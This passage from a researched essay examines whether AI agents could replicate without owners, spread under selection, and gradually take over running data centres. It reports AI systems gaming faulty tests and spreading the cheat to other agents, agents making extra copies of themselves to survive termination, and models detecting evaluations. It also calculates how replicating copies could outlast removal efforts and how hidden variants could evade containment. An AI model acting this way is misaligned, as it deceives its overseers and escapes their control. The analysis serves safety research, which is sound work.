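Qu and colleagues reply that an agent would need only a narrow type of profitable work, or only occasional profitable periods. This is plausible for an agent that can shut down its expensive parts and wait, since storing a few files costs almost nothing. But a dormant agent doesn't earn money or replicate, and during a long wait its accounts may lapse and its methods may stop working.

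### Copies that rent their model

An agent can avoid most of the work of replication by copying only its scaffold, prompts and memory and renting the model from a provider. An agent running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for personal agents, would need to transfer only the files that distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents, about 50 kilobytes, because the rest of the software is free to download.

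The Qwen model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much as the OpenClaw files. Over a slow connection of 10 megabits per second, the Qwen files would take about 26 hours to upload and the OpenClaw files a fraction of a second. The small copy can also run on the cheapest rented server, because the model runs elsewhere, and it can use a model too large for hijacked hardware. Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion weights (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). At two bytes each, 5 trillion weights would fill 10 terabytes.

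Copies that rely on a provider's model are easier to cut off than copies with their own weights, because every step they take depends on the provider. Cancelling one access key stops all the copies that share it, and the provider can also look for suspicious requests and train its models to refuse them. Every request also costs money, whereas a copy running its own weights on a hijacked computer uses electricity that the computer's owner pays for.

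A provider has to notice the copies before it can cut them off. Large providers handle trillions of tokens a day, and a copy that writes code and rents a server looks much like an ordinary customer doing the same. A copy that loses one account can try to open another or steal someone's API key, and its memory files will work with a different company's model.

How well providers can contain these agents therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind commercial ones. If only a few companies offer a model good enough to keep such an agent running, those companies can do a lot to stop it. Once an open-weight model is good enough, the agent can rent it from many small hosts or run it on its own machine.

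### Two conditions for growth

A population that rents its machines has to take in at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues write this as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*~inf~ + *C*~tool~ + *C*~cloud~ + *C*~tx~ + *C*~retry~

where E[*R*] is the expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs are for inference, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. For a copy that carries its own weights onto a hijacked machine, the costs of inference and servers fall to nearly zero. It may need no income at all.

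The other condition applies to every population: its reproduction number has to be above one. If *R* now stands for that number, then

*R* = attempts per day × success rate × days of survival

Suppose a copy finds a suitable target every two days, succeeds in 33% of attempts and survives for a week. Its reproduction number is 0.5 × 0.33 × 7 ≈ 1.16, so the population grows. If defenders cut survival to five days, the number falls to 0.83 and the population shrinks. The table shows the results for 100 initial copies in these two cases and in two others with a much lower success rate. All the inputs are invented except the 33%, which matches Qwen3.6-27B's success rate in Palisade's tests.

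| Attempts per day | Success rate | Days of survival | *R* | Copies in the tenth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 7 | 1.16 | about 420 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 0.83 | about 15 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 7 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 45 | 1.13 | about 325 |

Copies must survive for about six days to keep spreading if 33% of attempts to get into a machine succeed, and for 40 days if 5% succeed. An agent that rarely gets into a machine can therefore still spread if nobody notices it for that long, which is realistic on a neglected television box but much less so on an expensive server whose owner watches the bill.

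Qu and colleagues give a similar condition for persistence, that copies must appear faster than people take them down. The two conditions are equivalent if each copy faces the same risk of removal every day. In the first row, each copy produces 0.165 new ones a day and has a one-in-seven daily chance of removal, so the population grows by about 2% a day and doubles in about a month. Zhou and Freeman expect small replicators to double in days. If copies survived for a week on average, doubling every three days would require a reproduction number of about 2.6.

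When *R* is only slightly above one, a population can still easily die out by chance. Under the same assumptions, one that starts from a single copy dies out with probability 1/*R*, or about 87% for the first row. With ten initial copies, the probability falls to about 24%. Many small escapes could therefore disappear unnoticed before one takes hold, so a run of failed outbreaks would be weak evidence that the next one will fail too.

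The success rate is probably the least reliable input. According to Nolan, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, criticised Anthropic's experiments because the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread and the target machines required no login. Kurtzer said the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate what the headline claimed. Palisade's 33% success rate comes from similarly undefended machines, so using it in the formula gives an estimate that favours the replicator.

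The formula also treats the three inputs as fixed and the copies as independent. In a real outbreak, the easy targets would run out, as they did in the Toronto network, and a single security update or mass account closure could remove thousands of copies on the same day. But if the copies were spread across many kinds of device and many providers, any one measure would remove only some of them.

### Identity checks, shutdowns and competition

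An agent usually has to pass an identity check to rent a server. These checks stopped every model in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, though better image generators may since have weakened them. An agent may also be able to avoid the checks. Qu and colleagues point to services that sell inference for cryptocurrency and to early cloud services that accept it for servers. They also mention a platform where agents hire people for physical tasks. An agent could conceivably pay such a person to open an account.

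An agent that uses cryptocurrency is still vulnerable, because many cryptocurrencies record every payment publicly and the agent has to spend its money somewhere. Qu and colleagues say that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level, but they also suggest that authorities could freeze or seize an agent's funds. Both can be true if authorities act on the exchanges and hosting companies where the money goes. This would work best against agents that regularly buy large amounts of compute.

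Companies can also set limits before an agent gets loose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends caps on spending and on the number of copies, but describes rogue replication as at the edge of what a deploying organisation can manage. Once copies are running elsewhere, no single party has the authority to shut them all down.

Qu and colleagues conclude that control by cloud companies and governments affects how common self-sovereign agents are, and can't prevent them from existing. However, measures that make it harder to rent servers and shorten the average life of an account lower the reproduction number, which is the number of new copies per copy. If these measures keep that number below one, the population dies out rather than just becoming rare, unless people keep releasing new agents.

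Competition could be as serious an obstacle as shutdown. An ownerless agent that writes software or blog posts competes with companies that use the same or better models and can sign contracts, build a reputation and buy compute in bulk. Those companies also don't have to hide or keep moving between hosts. Qu and colleagues expect cheap, tireless agents to push down freelancers' wages. The same pressure would lower the agents' earnings. If 10,000 copies imitated the blogging agent, they would publish 20 million posts a week, and each post would probably no longer earn ten cents.

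An ownerless agent would have a better chance in markets that legitimate companies avoid. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for steady revenue may find that spam, phishing or fraud pays more than legal work and shift towards it, even if its developer never intended this. They think alignment training would reduce this risk but not remove it. The agent would also compete with criminals who have their own AI systems, but they risk prison and need to keep some of the profits, while the agent could continue as long as its income covered its costs.

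### Working for weeks without help

An agent also has to keep functioning. Bengio and colleagues doubted in February 2026 that AI systems could operate unaided for long, and Qu and colleagues raised the same problem that April. Agents build on their own earlier output, so a small mistake on the first day can affect everything that follows. An agent that tries to improve itself can also break things that used to work.

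The best-known measure of progress here is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the most it could measure with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new and harder tasks and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

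Agents can now do more than a day's worth of skilled work without help, sometimes much more, which answers part of the doubt from February. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents recreating complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, so it can't run reliably for 27 hours. If the risk of failure were the same for each hour of work, the agent would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about four hours, and it would have about a 1% chance of completing 168 hours of work without a failure. At the current rate of progress, the 50% horizon would reach 168 hours around September 2027.

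The calculation understates an agent's chances in one respect. Keeping itself running consists of many small tasks, such as paying a bill or restarting a program, and an agent can recover from most mistakes if it notices them. A population can recover even better, since the other copies keep running after one makes a fatal error. But the copies may all share the weakness that caused the error, and they would have to fix problems on machines where somebody may be trying to remove them.

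METR's time horizons also come from tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. Running an ownerless business involves both kinds of work. It is easy to check whether a payment has arrived, but it takes judgement to tell whether a new line of business will last or whether an investigator is watching, and the answer may become clear only when it is too late.

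The best public models have the longest time horizons, but the most independent copies can't use them. A copy that carries its own weights has to use an open-weight model, and on a household device it has to use a small one. An agent that rents a stronger model can plan and recover better, but it then depends on the provider again.

### Would a small population matter?

One view is that a few thousand surviving copies, with a reproduction number that stayed close to one, would be a nuisance comparable to existing malware. People would pay for better security and lose more money to scams, and some of their devices would run slowly. The copies would have little computing power, since even two million hijacked television boxes would match only about 40 data-centre processors. Nobody would depend on the copies, so people could remove any they found without losing anything they valued. Some people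 who worry about more capable AI systems would welcome an early, visible outbreak as a warning.

Qu and colleagues disagree that rare agents would be insignificant, comparing them with early malware, botnets and blockchain systems, which started at the fringes and had lasting effects. METR wrote in a 2023 report that even unsophisticated attacks can do serious harm when a large population of AI systems carries them out. That argument applies best to a population that is already large, but it is also a reason to worry about one that might grow.

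The history of botnets supports a middle position, because botnets can be very persistent without becoming a threat to civilisation. In January 2021, police from several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, one of the most damaging botnets of its time, but it was spreading again within a year. However, people rebuilt Emotet, and an ownerless population of AI copies would have to recover without that help.

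Anthropic's researchers want people to make devices harder to infect, but also to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Preparing for that world makes most sense if the copies can become more capable after they have spread. Ordinary malware has the abilities its developers gave it, but a surviving agent could download a better open-weight model soon after the model's release and use it from machines and accounts it already held. The population could then become dangerous without growing, even if it was harmless when people decided to tolerate it.

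## Would selection favour AI systems that spread and hold on to resources?

Selection could also make ownerless copies harder to remove, if the copies differed from one another and the better survivors left more copies. Selection among them would favour spreading and holding on to resources almost by definition. Among commercial AI products, selection favours whatever developers and customers choose to keep. They often keep obedient systems, but they also keep systems they would find hard to do without. Nobody has yet observed AI agents evolving outside human control.

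### The conditions for selection

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to software. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that a process can meet the conditions to different degrees, and that the degree affects what evolves.

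AI products vary, since companies sell different models and customers adapt them to different jobs. They also inherit traits, because developers reuse code, data and training methods from earlier models and imitate successful rivals. Hendrycks counts this as inheritance because selection requires only resemblance, not exact copying. Popular products get more servers and successors, but people build those successors. Boudry and Friederich add that developers share improvements between product lines and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, which makes lines of descent hard to trace and weakens the comparison with biology.

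For ownerless copies, inheritance is nearly perfect, and a copy that hides well will probably leave more copies than one that doesn't. Variation is the condition they may not meet. Copying a file normally produces an identical file, and if every copy is identical, which ones survive depends only on luck. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of selection for this reason. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) similarly describes AI models in general as single entities that can't generate variation by themselves.

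However, agents can vary without copying errors. The Toronto worm sometimes changed its own code, and the agents in Zhou and Freeman's tests did better when they received notes from earlier agents. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian evolution, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) applies the term to AI systems that inherit what their predecessors learned. Evolving AI could also improve by design instead of relying on useful random mutations, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary.

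The objection that exact copying leaves selection no variation to act on is stronger for weights than for scaffolds and memory files. An agent can rewrite its prompt in seconds, but retraining a model takes far more compute than a television box has. Copies without an owner would mostly differ in their methods, and the model they ran would limit how good those methods could get.

### How quickly an advantage spreads

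The replicator equation describes how a variant's share of a population changes:

d*x*~i~/d*t* = *x*~i~(*f*~i~ − *f̄*)

Here *x*~i~ is the share of variant *i*, *f*~i~ is its growth rate and *f̄* is the average growth rate of the population. A variant's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. When generations don't overlap, the new share is *x*~i~ × *f*~i~/*f̄*, where *f*~i~ is the number of copies each copy leaves in the next generation.

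Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 5% more copies per member each generation than the rest. The ratio of the variant to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5% each generation. The variant reaches half the population when 1.05^*n* = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 generations.

A product's generation is the time between one release and the next release built from it, usually months. A generation of ownerless copies is the average time from when a copy starts running to when the copies it makes start running, which was about a week in the earlier example of copies that survive for seven days.

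| Advantage per generation | Generations to go from 1% to 50% | Time at one week each | Time at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94 | 1.8 years | 31 years |
| 40% | 14 | 14 weeks | 4.7 years |
| 100% | 7 | 7 weeks | 2.3 years |

Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could modify themselves thousands of times an hour and go through several generations in minutes. But selection may be slower than modification. A version that hides better gains an advantage only once defenders have had time to find the others, so a generation can't be much shorter than the time that takes.

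The equation describes each variant's share of the population, not the population's size, so a variant can take over a population that is dying out. But if each copy produces an average of 0.8 new ones, a million copies will disappear in about 60 generations, before a variant with a 5% advantage has grown from 1% of the population to half. A useful new variant can also disappear by chance. In an otherwise stable population, a variant with a 5% advantage that starts as a single copy has about a 95% chance of dying out.

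Attempts to remove copies of an AI system can greatly increase the advantage of variants that evade removal. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They warn that imperfect containment selects for the ability to evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes this warning and accepts it.

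The earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose defenders cut the survival of ordinary copies from seven days to five, but 1% of the copies hide well enough to still last seven. The ordinary copies now have a reproduction number of about 0.83 and the hidden ones about 1.16, an advantage of 40%. A population of 10,000 would shrink to about 1,400 in 14 generations, which would look like success. By then, more than half of the remaining copies would be hidden ones, and the population would be about to grow again.

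### Hendrycks's argument

One of Hendrycks's two premises is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Companies and armies that give AI systems more freedom may outperform those that don't, and this competition could make safety measures less effective. For example, an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law". It will do better whenever it can gain from breaking the law unnoticed, so more people will copy it.

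Hendrycks's other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By this he means behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Cooperation also evolves, but he doubts that the usual reasons for it would protect people. Animals often help those that can return the favour, but people may have little to offer much more capable AI systems. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems are more closely related to one another than to us. Groups that cooperate can outcompete other groups, but a group of only AI systems might outcompete one that also includes people.

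Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones. Tierra provides some support for this. It is a simulated environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. According to Boudry, parasites, deception and arms races emerged there without human oversight. But Tierra's programs are far simpler than AI agents, and people had set up the environment so that programs would evolve.

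Hendrycks's most convincing example compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be inconvenient. People are more likely to remove the first, so the second kind becomes more common. This requires neither copying nor a selfish motive. Balancing software in a power grid could survive because it is inconvenient to switch off, even if its developers never tried to make it hard to remove.

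### Developers as breeders

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient. The evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild animals, whose reproduction nobody controls. In the usual biological sense, a population is domesticated if people control which of its members reproduce. AI systems have met that definition so far, because developers decide which models to build on.

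Even AI systems that rewrite themselves can be domesticated. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write new versions of them, and tests each version on programming tasks. Müller and colleagues think this setup is getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents are used to produce new versions.

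Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Hendrycks also doubts that developers are as free to choose as farmers. He thinks a company that selects whatever keeps it competitive is carrying out natural selection, and that it may be unable to select against a trait once it depends on the system. His reply is strongest for systems that people can't easily remove. For other systems, its strength depends on which traits competition rewards.

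Competition may favour obedient AI systems. Boudry argues that companies, regulators and consumers all want helpful and cooperative systems, and that developers retrain models that appear to deceive people. Müller and colleagues respond that selection continues after a developer releases a model. Online platforms may select for engagement, criminals may select for the ability to attack, and anyone can modify an open-weight model. Boudry answers that these groups also choose which traits to select for, and that their different aims make it less likely that all AI systems will develop in the same dangerous direction.

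This answer works well for traits that only some users want, but less well for traits that are useful for almost any purpose, such as being difficult to remove. An advertising agent and a piece of malware have little else in common, but both make their users more money the longer they run.

Buyers can also select only for what they can observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and so could miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that animal breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. But an AI system, unlike a dog, may be able to tell that it is being tested. Some models in RepliBench noticed that they were in a simulation. Selecting for obedience could therefore produce systems that obey only when someone seems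 to be checking.

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system might hide its motives, but point out that this assumes the system is already selfish. For selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and correcting it. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect this.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

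A faulty check can also encourage bad behaviour in agents whose weights never change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem, and in almost all cases one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were instructed not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer.

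Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, and a program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated.

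Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours without labels. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and not all models behaved the same way. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If training explains some of that difference, developers can select against this kind of copying, which would be consistent with the domestication argument.

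The study shows that agents can pick up a behaviour from a text file, without retraining. Some versions spread better than others. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Behaviours that vary and spread at different rates could themselves undergo selection within a group of agents.

Cheating also spread among agents at Google DeepMind, where nobody had planted a cheater. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and the exploit spread through a shared library and later through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others objected.

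There is much less evidence that later agents inherit the habit of cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or a training set.

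The study provides no evidence about replication. Vaid's software started every agent, and agents gained no money, compute or extra copies by cheating. The number of cheaters grew because existing agents started cheating.

Ownerless AI copies could still spread useful methods by sharing notes. If one copy found a better way to hide, unrelated copies could adopt it within hours instead of waiting for that copy's descendants to outnumber the others. The population would adapt faster, but selection between copies would matter less because they would all use the same method.

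### How to recognise an escape

The best sign of an escape would be a trait that becomes more common among unauthorised copies over several generations, even though the people responsible for the system are trying to remove it. Under domestication, a trait that breeders reject should become rarer. If agents that ignore shutdown commands keep increasing while their developer deletes every one it finds, survival rather than the developer's choice is determining which agents reproduce.

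Both parts of this test are necessary. An unwanted trait could spread through authorised copies because customers like it or because the developer's tests miss it, which would be bad breeding but not escape. A single unauthorised copy would be an escape, but it would not be evidence of selection until its descendants differed in how well they survived.

To apply the test, people would need to know which copy produced which. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) recommends studying reproductive histories to see which inherited variants contribute to later generations. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want developers of high-impact agents to keep such records for prompts, memories, tools and modified models. Developers could do this for their own products, but investigators would have to reconstruct the family tree of ownerless copies from seized machines,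 as virologists do from samples of a virus.

No published experiment has met this test. Müller and colleagues cite Palisade's work as evidence that AI systems can already make unauthorised copies of themselves, but the Palisade researchers had told the agents to copy themselves. The Toronto worm reached at most seven generations. Over that many generations, a variant with a 5% advantage would grow from 1% of the population to only 1.4%.

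Escape would not necessarily lead to blind evolution either. Boudry and Friederich think that sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own changes, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models such evolution as a directed search through possible programs. The theory assumes that people will at first decide which lines of AI systems receive compute. If the systems later made that decision themselves, the traits that spread would depend on the systems' goals as well as on what helped them survive.

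## How could the running of data centres and software pass to AI step by step?

A company could hand its operations over to AI by granting a series of permissions, each of which saves money and seems easy to withdraw. Companies already let AI agents diagnose faults and propose repairs, and Anthropic's model writes most of Anthropic's code. Companies are more cautious about letting agents act without approval, partly because agents still fail unpredictably. They will probably become less cautious if agents become more reliable, but some of the later permissions would be very expensive to withdraw.

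Over several years, a cloud company might let one operations agent diagnose faults, propose fixes, apply fixes without review, add servers within a budget, buy new capacity, and manage model updates and credentials, the passwords and keys that people and programs use to get into a system. Unlike an ownerless copy, this agent wouldn't have to hide or earn money, because the company would pay for it and want it to keep running.

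### Diagnosing faults and proposing fixes

Online services have engineers on call at night. When an alarm goes off, an engineer has to find out whether the fault is real, what caused it and which customers it affects. This work is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), and most of it is searching logs, which are records of what programs have done. The first permission lets an AI agent do this searching.

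The team at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that runs the servers behind the AI coding product Kiro has given an AI agent read-only access to its cloud accounts. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent posted a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step, and the engineer on call replied with one sentence. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information.

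The team gains speed and some analysis that nobody would otherwise do. In an earlier incident, the agent matched every error to the group of servers that had handled the request, and traced 96.5% of the errors to two groups. The engineers can still ignore a diagnosis and search the logs themselves. If they took the permission back, they would lose sleep and repair faults more slowly, but they would lose little else, because the agent's 107 playbooks are plain text files that engineers review. The agent's own requests pass through the service it diagnoses, so AI is already helping to maintain infrastructure that AI depends on.

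This first permission has spread quickly. *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG, and the MCP* (Papapanagiotou, 2025), a talk from Amazon, described how a large operations team had started giving language models its logs, configuration files and tickets. In April 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported the general release of AWS DevOps Agent, which can also investigate applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on customers' own machines. By December, agents were taking over coordinating the response to a failure, according to *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026).

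Some companies can start handing this work to AI without buying anything. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) points out that the coding agents engineers already use can investigate a system that runs on Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts, stops and moves other programs across a cluster of machines. At Anthropic, Claude responds first when the system that builds and tests the company's code fails. In one case described in *Claude on call*, about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when a new setting took effect that morning.

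Most of these accounts come from companies that sell the agents, so they probably describe the agents' better results. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gives a more cautious view. Palcuie rates Claude as superhuman at reading logs, but finds that it still struggles to tell causes from correlations and can't replace human judgement.

With the second permission, the agent also writes the repair. AWS says its agent proposes the exact operation, the resource it would affect and the steps for undoing it, and that "nothing runs until you approve". *Stories from the Factory Floor*, by the software company LaunchDarkly, describes three agents that respond to an alert and propose a code change without routine human help. AWS's agent also studies past incidents and recommends ways to prevent new ones, which extends its role from repairing a system to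 redesigning it.

The company saves the time it takes to write a fix, and people can still reject any fix the agent proposes. To go back, engineers would have to write the fixes again, which they can do as long as they stay in practice. But the person who approves a fix now depends on the agent for the diagnosis, the evidence and the remedy. An engineer with two minutes at three in the morning can check whether the agent's account makes sense, but not whether the agent has missed another cause.

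Permissions can also grow without any decision by the customer. AWS's *What's new* (2026) records that the standard access policy for the agent's operator app gained two permissions in October, which customers received without having to change anything. Both only let the app look up information, so this case is harmless, but a supplier could add more powerful permissions in the same way.

### Applying fixes without review

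The third permission lets the agent make changes that nobody has checked. This shortens the company's outages, since some faults do damage before a person can read a proposal. People can still stop the agent, read its records and reverse its changes, but taking this permission back gets harder as the agent makes more changes.

Suppose the agent makes 20,000 changes a day and a careful review takes six minutes. Reviewing all of them would take 2,000 hours, a full day's work for 250 people. A company with 25 reviewers could carefully review one change in ten, or spend 36 seconds on each.

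The company reached 20,000 changes a day only because no one had to read them, and other teams then came to rely on the faster pace. To restore full review, the company would have to hire 250 people who understand the system or make far fewer changes.

A sensible compromise is to review only the dangerous changes. If those are 2% of the total, five people can check them all. But at this volume, software would have to sort the dangerous changes from the safe ones. The company would then depend on that software, which would probably be another AI system.

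### Code that AI writes at AI companies

The best evidence that review is falling behind comes from Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The 80% is also a share of lines, and Anthropic considers it conservative because the company can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. None of these figures measures who decides what the code should do, and engineers still direct and review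 the work.

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the load on reviewers is growing elsewhere too. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is an improvement, since the checks in use at the time had missed those bugs, but most would still have got through. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the author and the reviewer may also share blind spots.

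Review thins out partly because of volume and partly because reviewers find fewer mistakes as the agent improves. If one change in 50 contains a fault, a reviewer who spends six minutes on each change finds a fault about every five hours. If the rate falls to one in 5,000, the reviewer works for 500 hours, or about three months, between faults. That makes it hard for the reviewer to pay attention and for a manager to justify the salary, even though the remaining faults may be as serious as the earlier ones.

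Anthropic's staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier, even on the hardest tasks. Anthropic treats this as a sign that Claude's work has improved, which is plausible, because Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But another Claude model judged whether those tasks succeeded. Staff may also intervene less because they follow the work less closely. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

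### Adding servers within a budget

The fourth permission lets the agent decide when the service needs more machines and rent them or switch them on. Autoscaling cloud software already does this by fixed rules. An agent could do better by detecting, for example, that a surge in requests comes from a faulty program rather than from customers.

People can still lower the budget, provided that the agent can't change it. Taking the permission back would mean returning to the fixed rules, which would waste some machines and cause some slow periods. The disruption would be small as long as somebody has kept the old rules working. When Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in several of its data centres in 2018, the operators could return to the older automatic controls at any time.

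If an agent runs on the machines it manages, adding servers can mean copying itself. At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested 21 model variants in two such situations (*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, 2025). Each agent ran as a service on a Kubernetes cluster and had to keep that service healthy, under instructions that never mentioned copying.

In the first scenario, the service became overloaded, and three copies of the agent were enough to handle the load. In the second, an automated process kept shutting copies down to free resources, and the agent had to keep its service available. The researchers ran each scenario ten times per variant and recorded how often the agent made more copies than it needed. The table gives the results for some of the models.

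| Model | Too many copies under overload | Too many copies under threat of termination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |

Fourteen of the 21 variants made too many copies at least once under overload, and 11 did under threat of termination. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. That conclusion is too strong for some of them, which made too many copies in only one trial out of ten. Seven variants made too many copies in at least half of their trials under overload, and eight did under threat of termination.

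The results also varied greatly with the situation. Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly two new copies in every overload trial and then stopped, but it made an average of 6.3 under threat of termination. An operator who had tested it only under overload would have concluded that it was safe.

### How far the experiment invited copying

Copying was the right response to the overload, and it takes a single command in Kubernetes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether these agents could copy themselves onto an unprepared machine. The agents running on closed models copied only their scaffolds.

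The termination scenario gave the agent even more reason to copy itself. The researchers told it to take "appropriate measures to ensure uninterrupted service availability" while the number of copies fell, and they counted the task as complete only if it created a separate group of copies that the shutdown process would not reach. An agent that was only following instructions would therefore look the same as one that wanted to survive.

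Many of the extra copies seem to have come from confusion. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a new group of three copies, which should have been enough. It then saw that the original group was still shrinking and created another three. A small Qwen model picked the first service on an alphabetical list instead of its own, increased it to five copies and then to ten, and left its own service overloaded.

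A further test is more informative because it set the duty against a prohibition. The researchers repeated the overload scenario but told the agents not to consume any of the cluster's resources. The o4-mini agent made copies in two trials out of ten, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made none. Qwen3-32B still made copies in nine. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in all ten trials. When the researchers also told the agents that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini made copies in three trials instead of two, too small a change to support their conclusion that survival pressure brings the risk back.

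Zhang and colleagues argue that the set-up is realistic for individual developers and small teams, who often give an agent direct control of a cluster with no approval step. They cite a real case in which a misconfigured agent kept adding copies on a user's cluster indefinitely. Their argument applies less to large cloud companies, which limit what each program can use.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the same laboratory's February 2026 follow-up, reports the termination results for the same 21 variants, so it isn't independent confirmation. The newer models elsewhere in the report, such as GPT-5.2, weren't given this test.

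The experiments still identify a practical problem in deciding what the agent should do when its copies start to disappear. A spending limit outside the agent's control would stop runaway copying under overload, but it wouldn't settle this. A deliberate shutdown can look the same as a fault from inside the cluster, and the agent's job is to repair faults. An operator who wants to be able to stop such an agent has to give it a reliable way to tell the two apart, and test that it then lets a shutdown proceed.

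### Buying capacity and managing credentials

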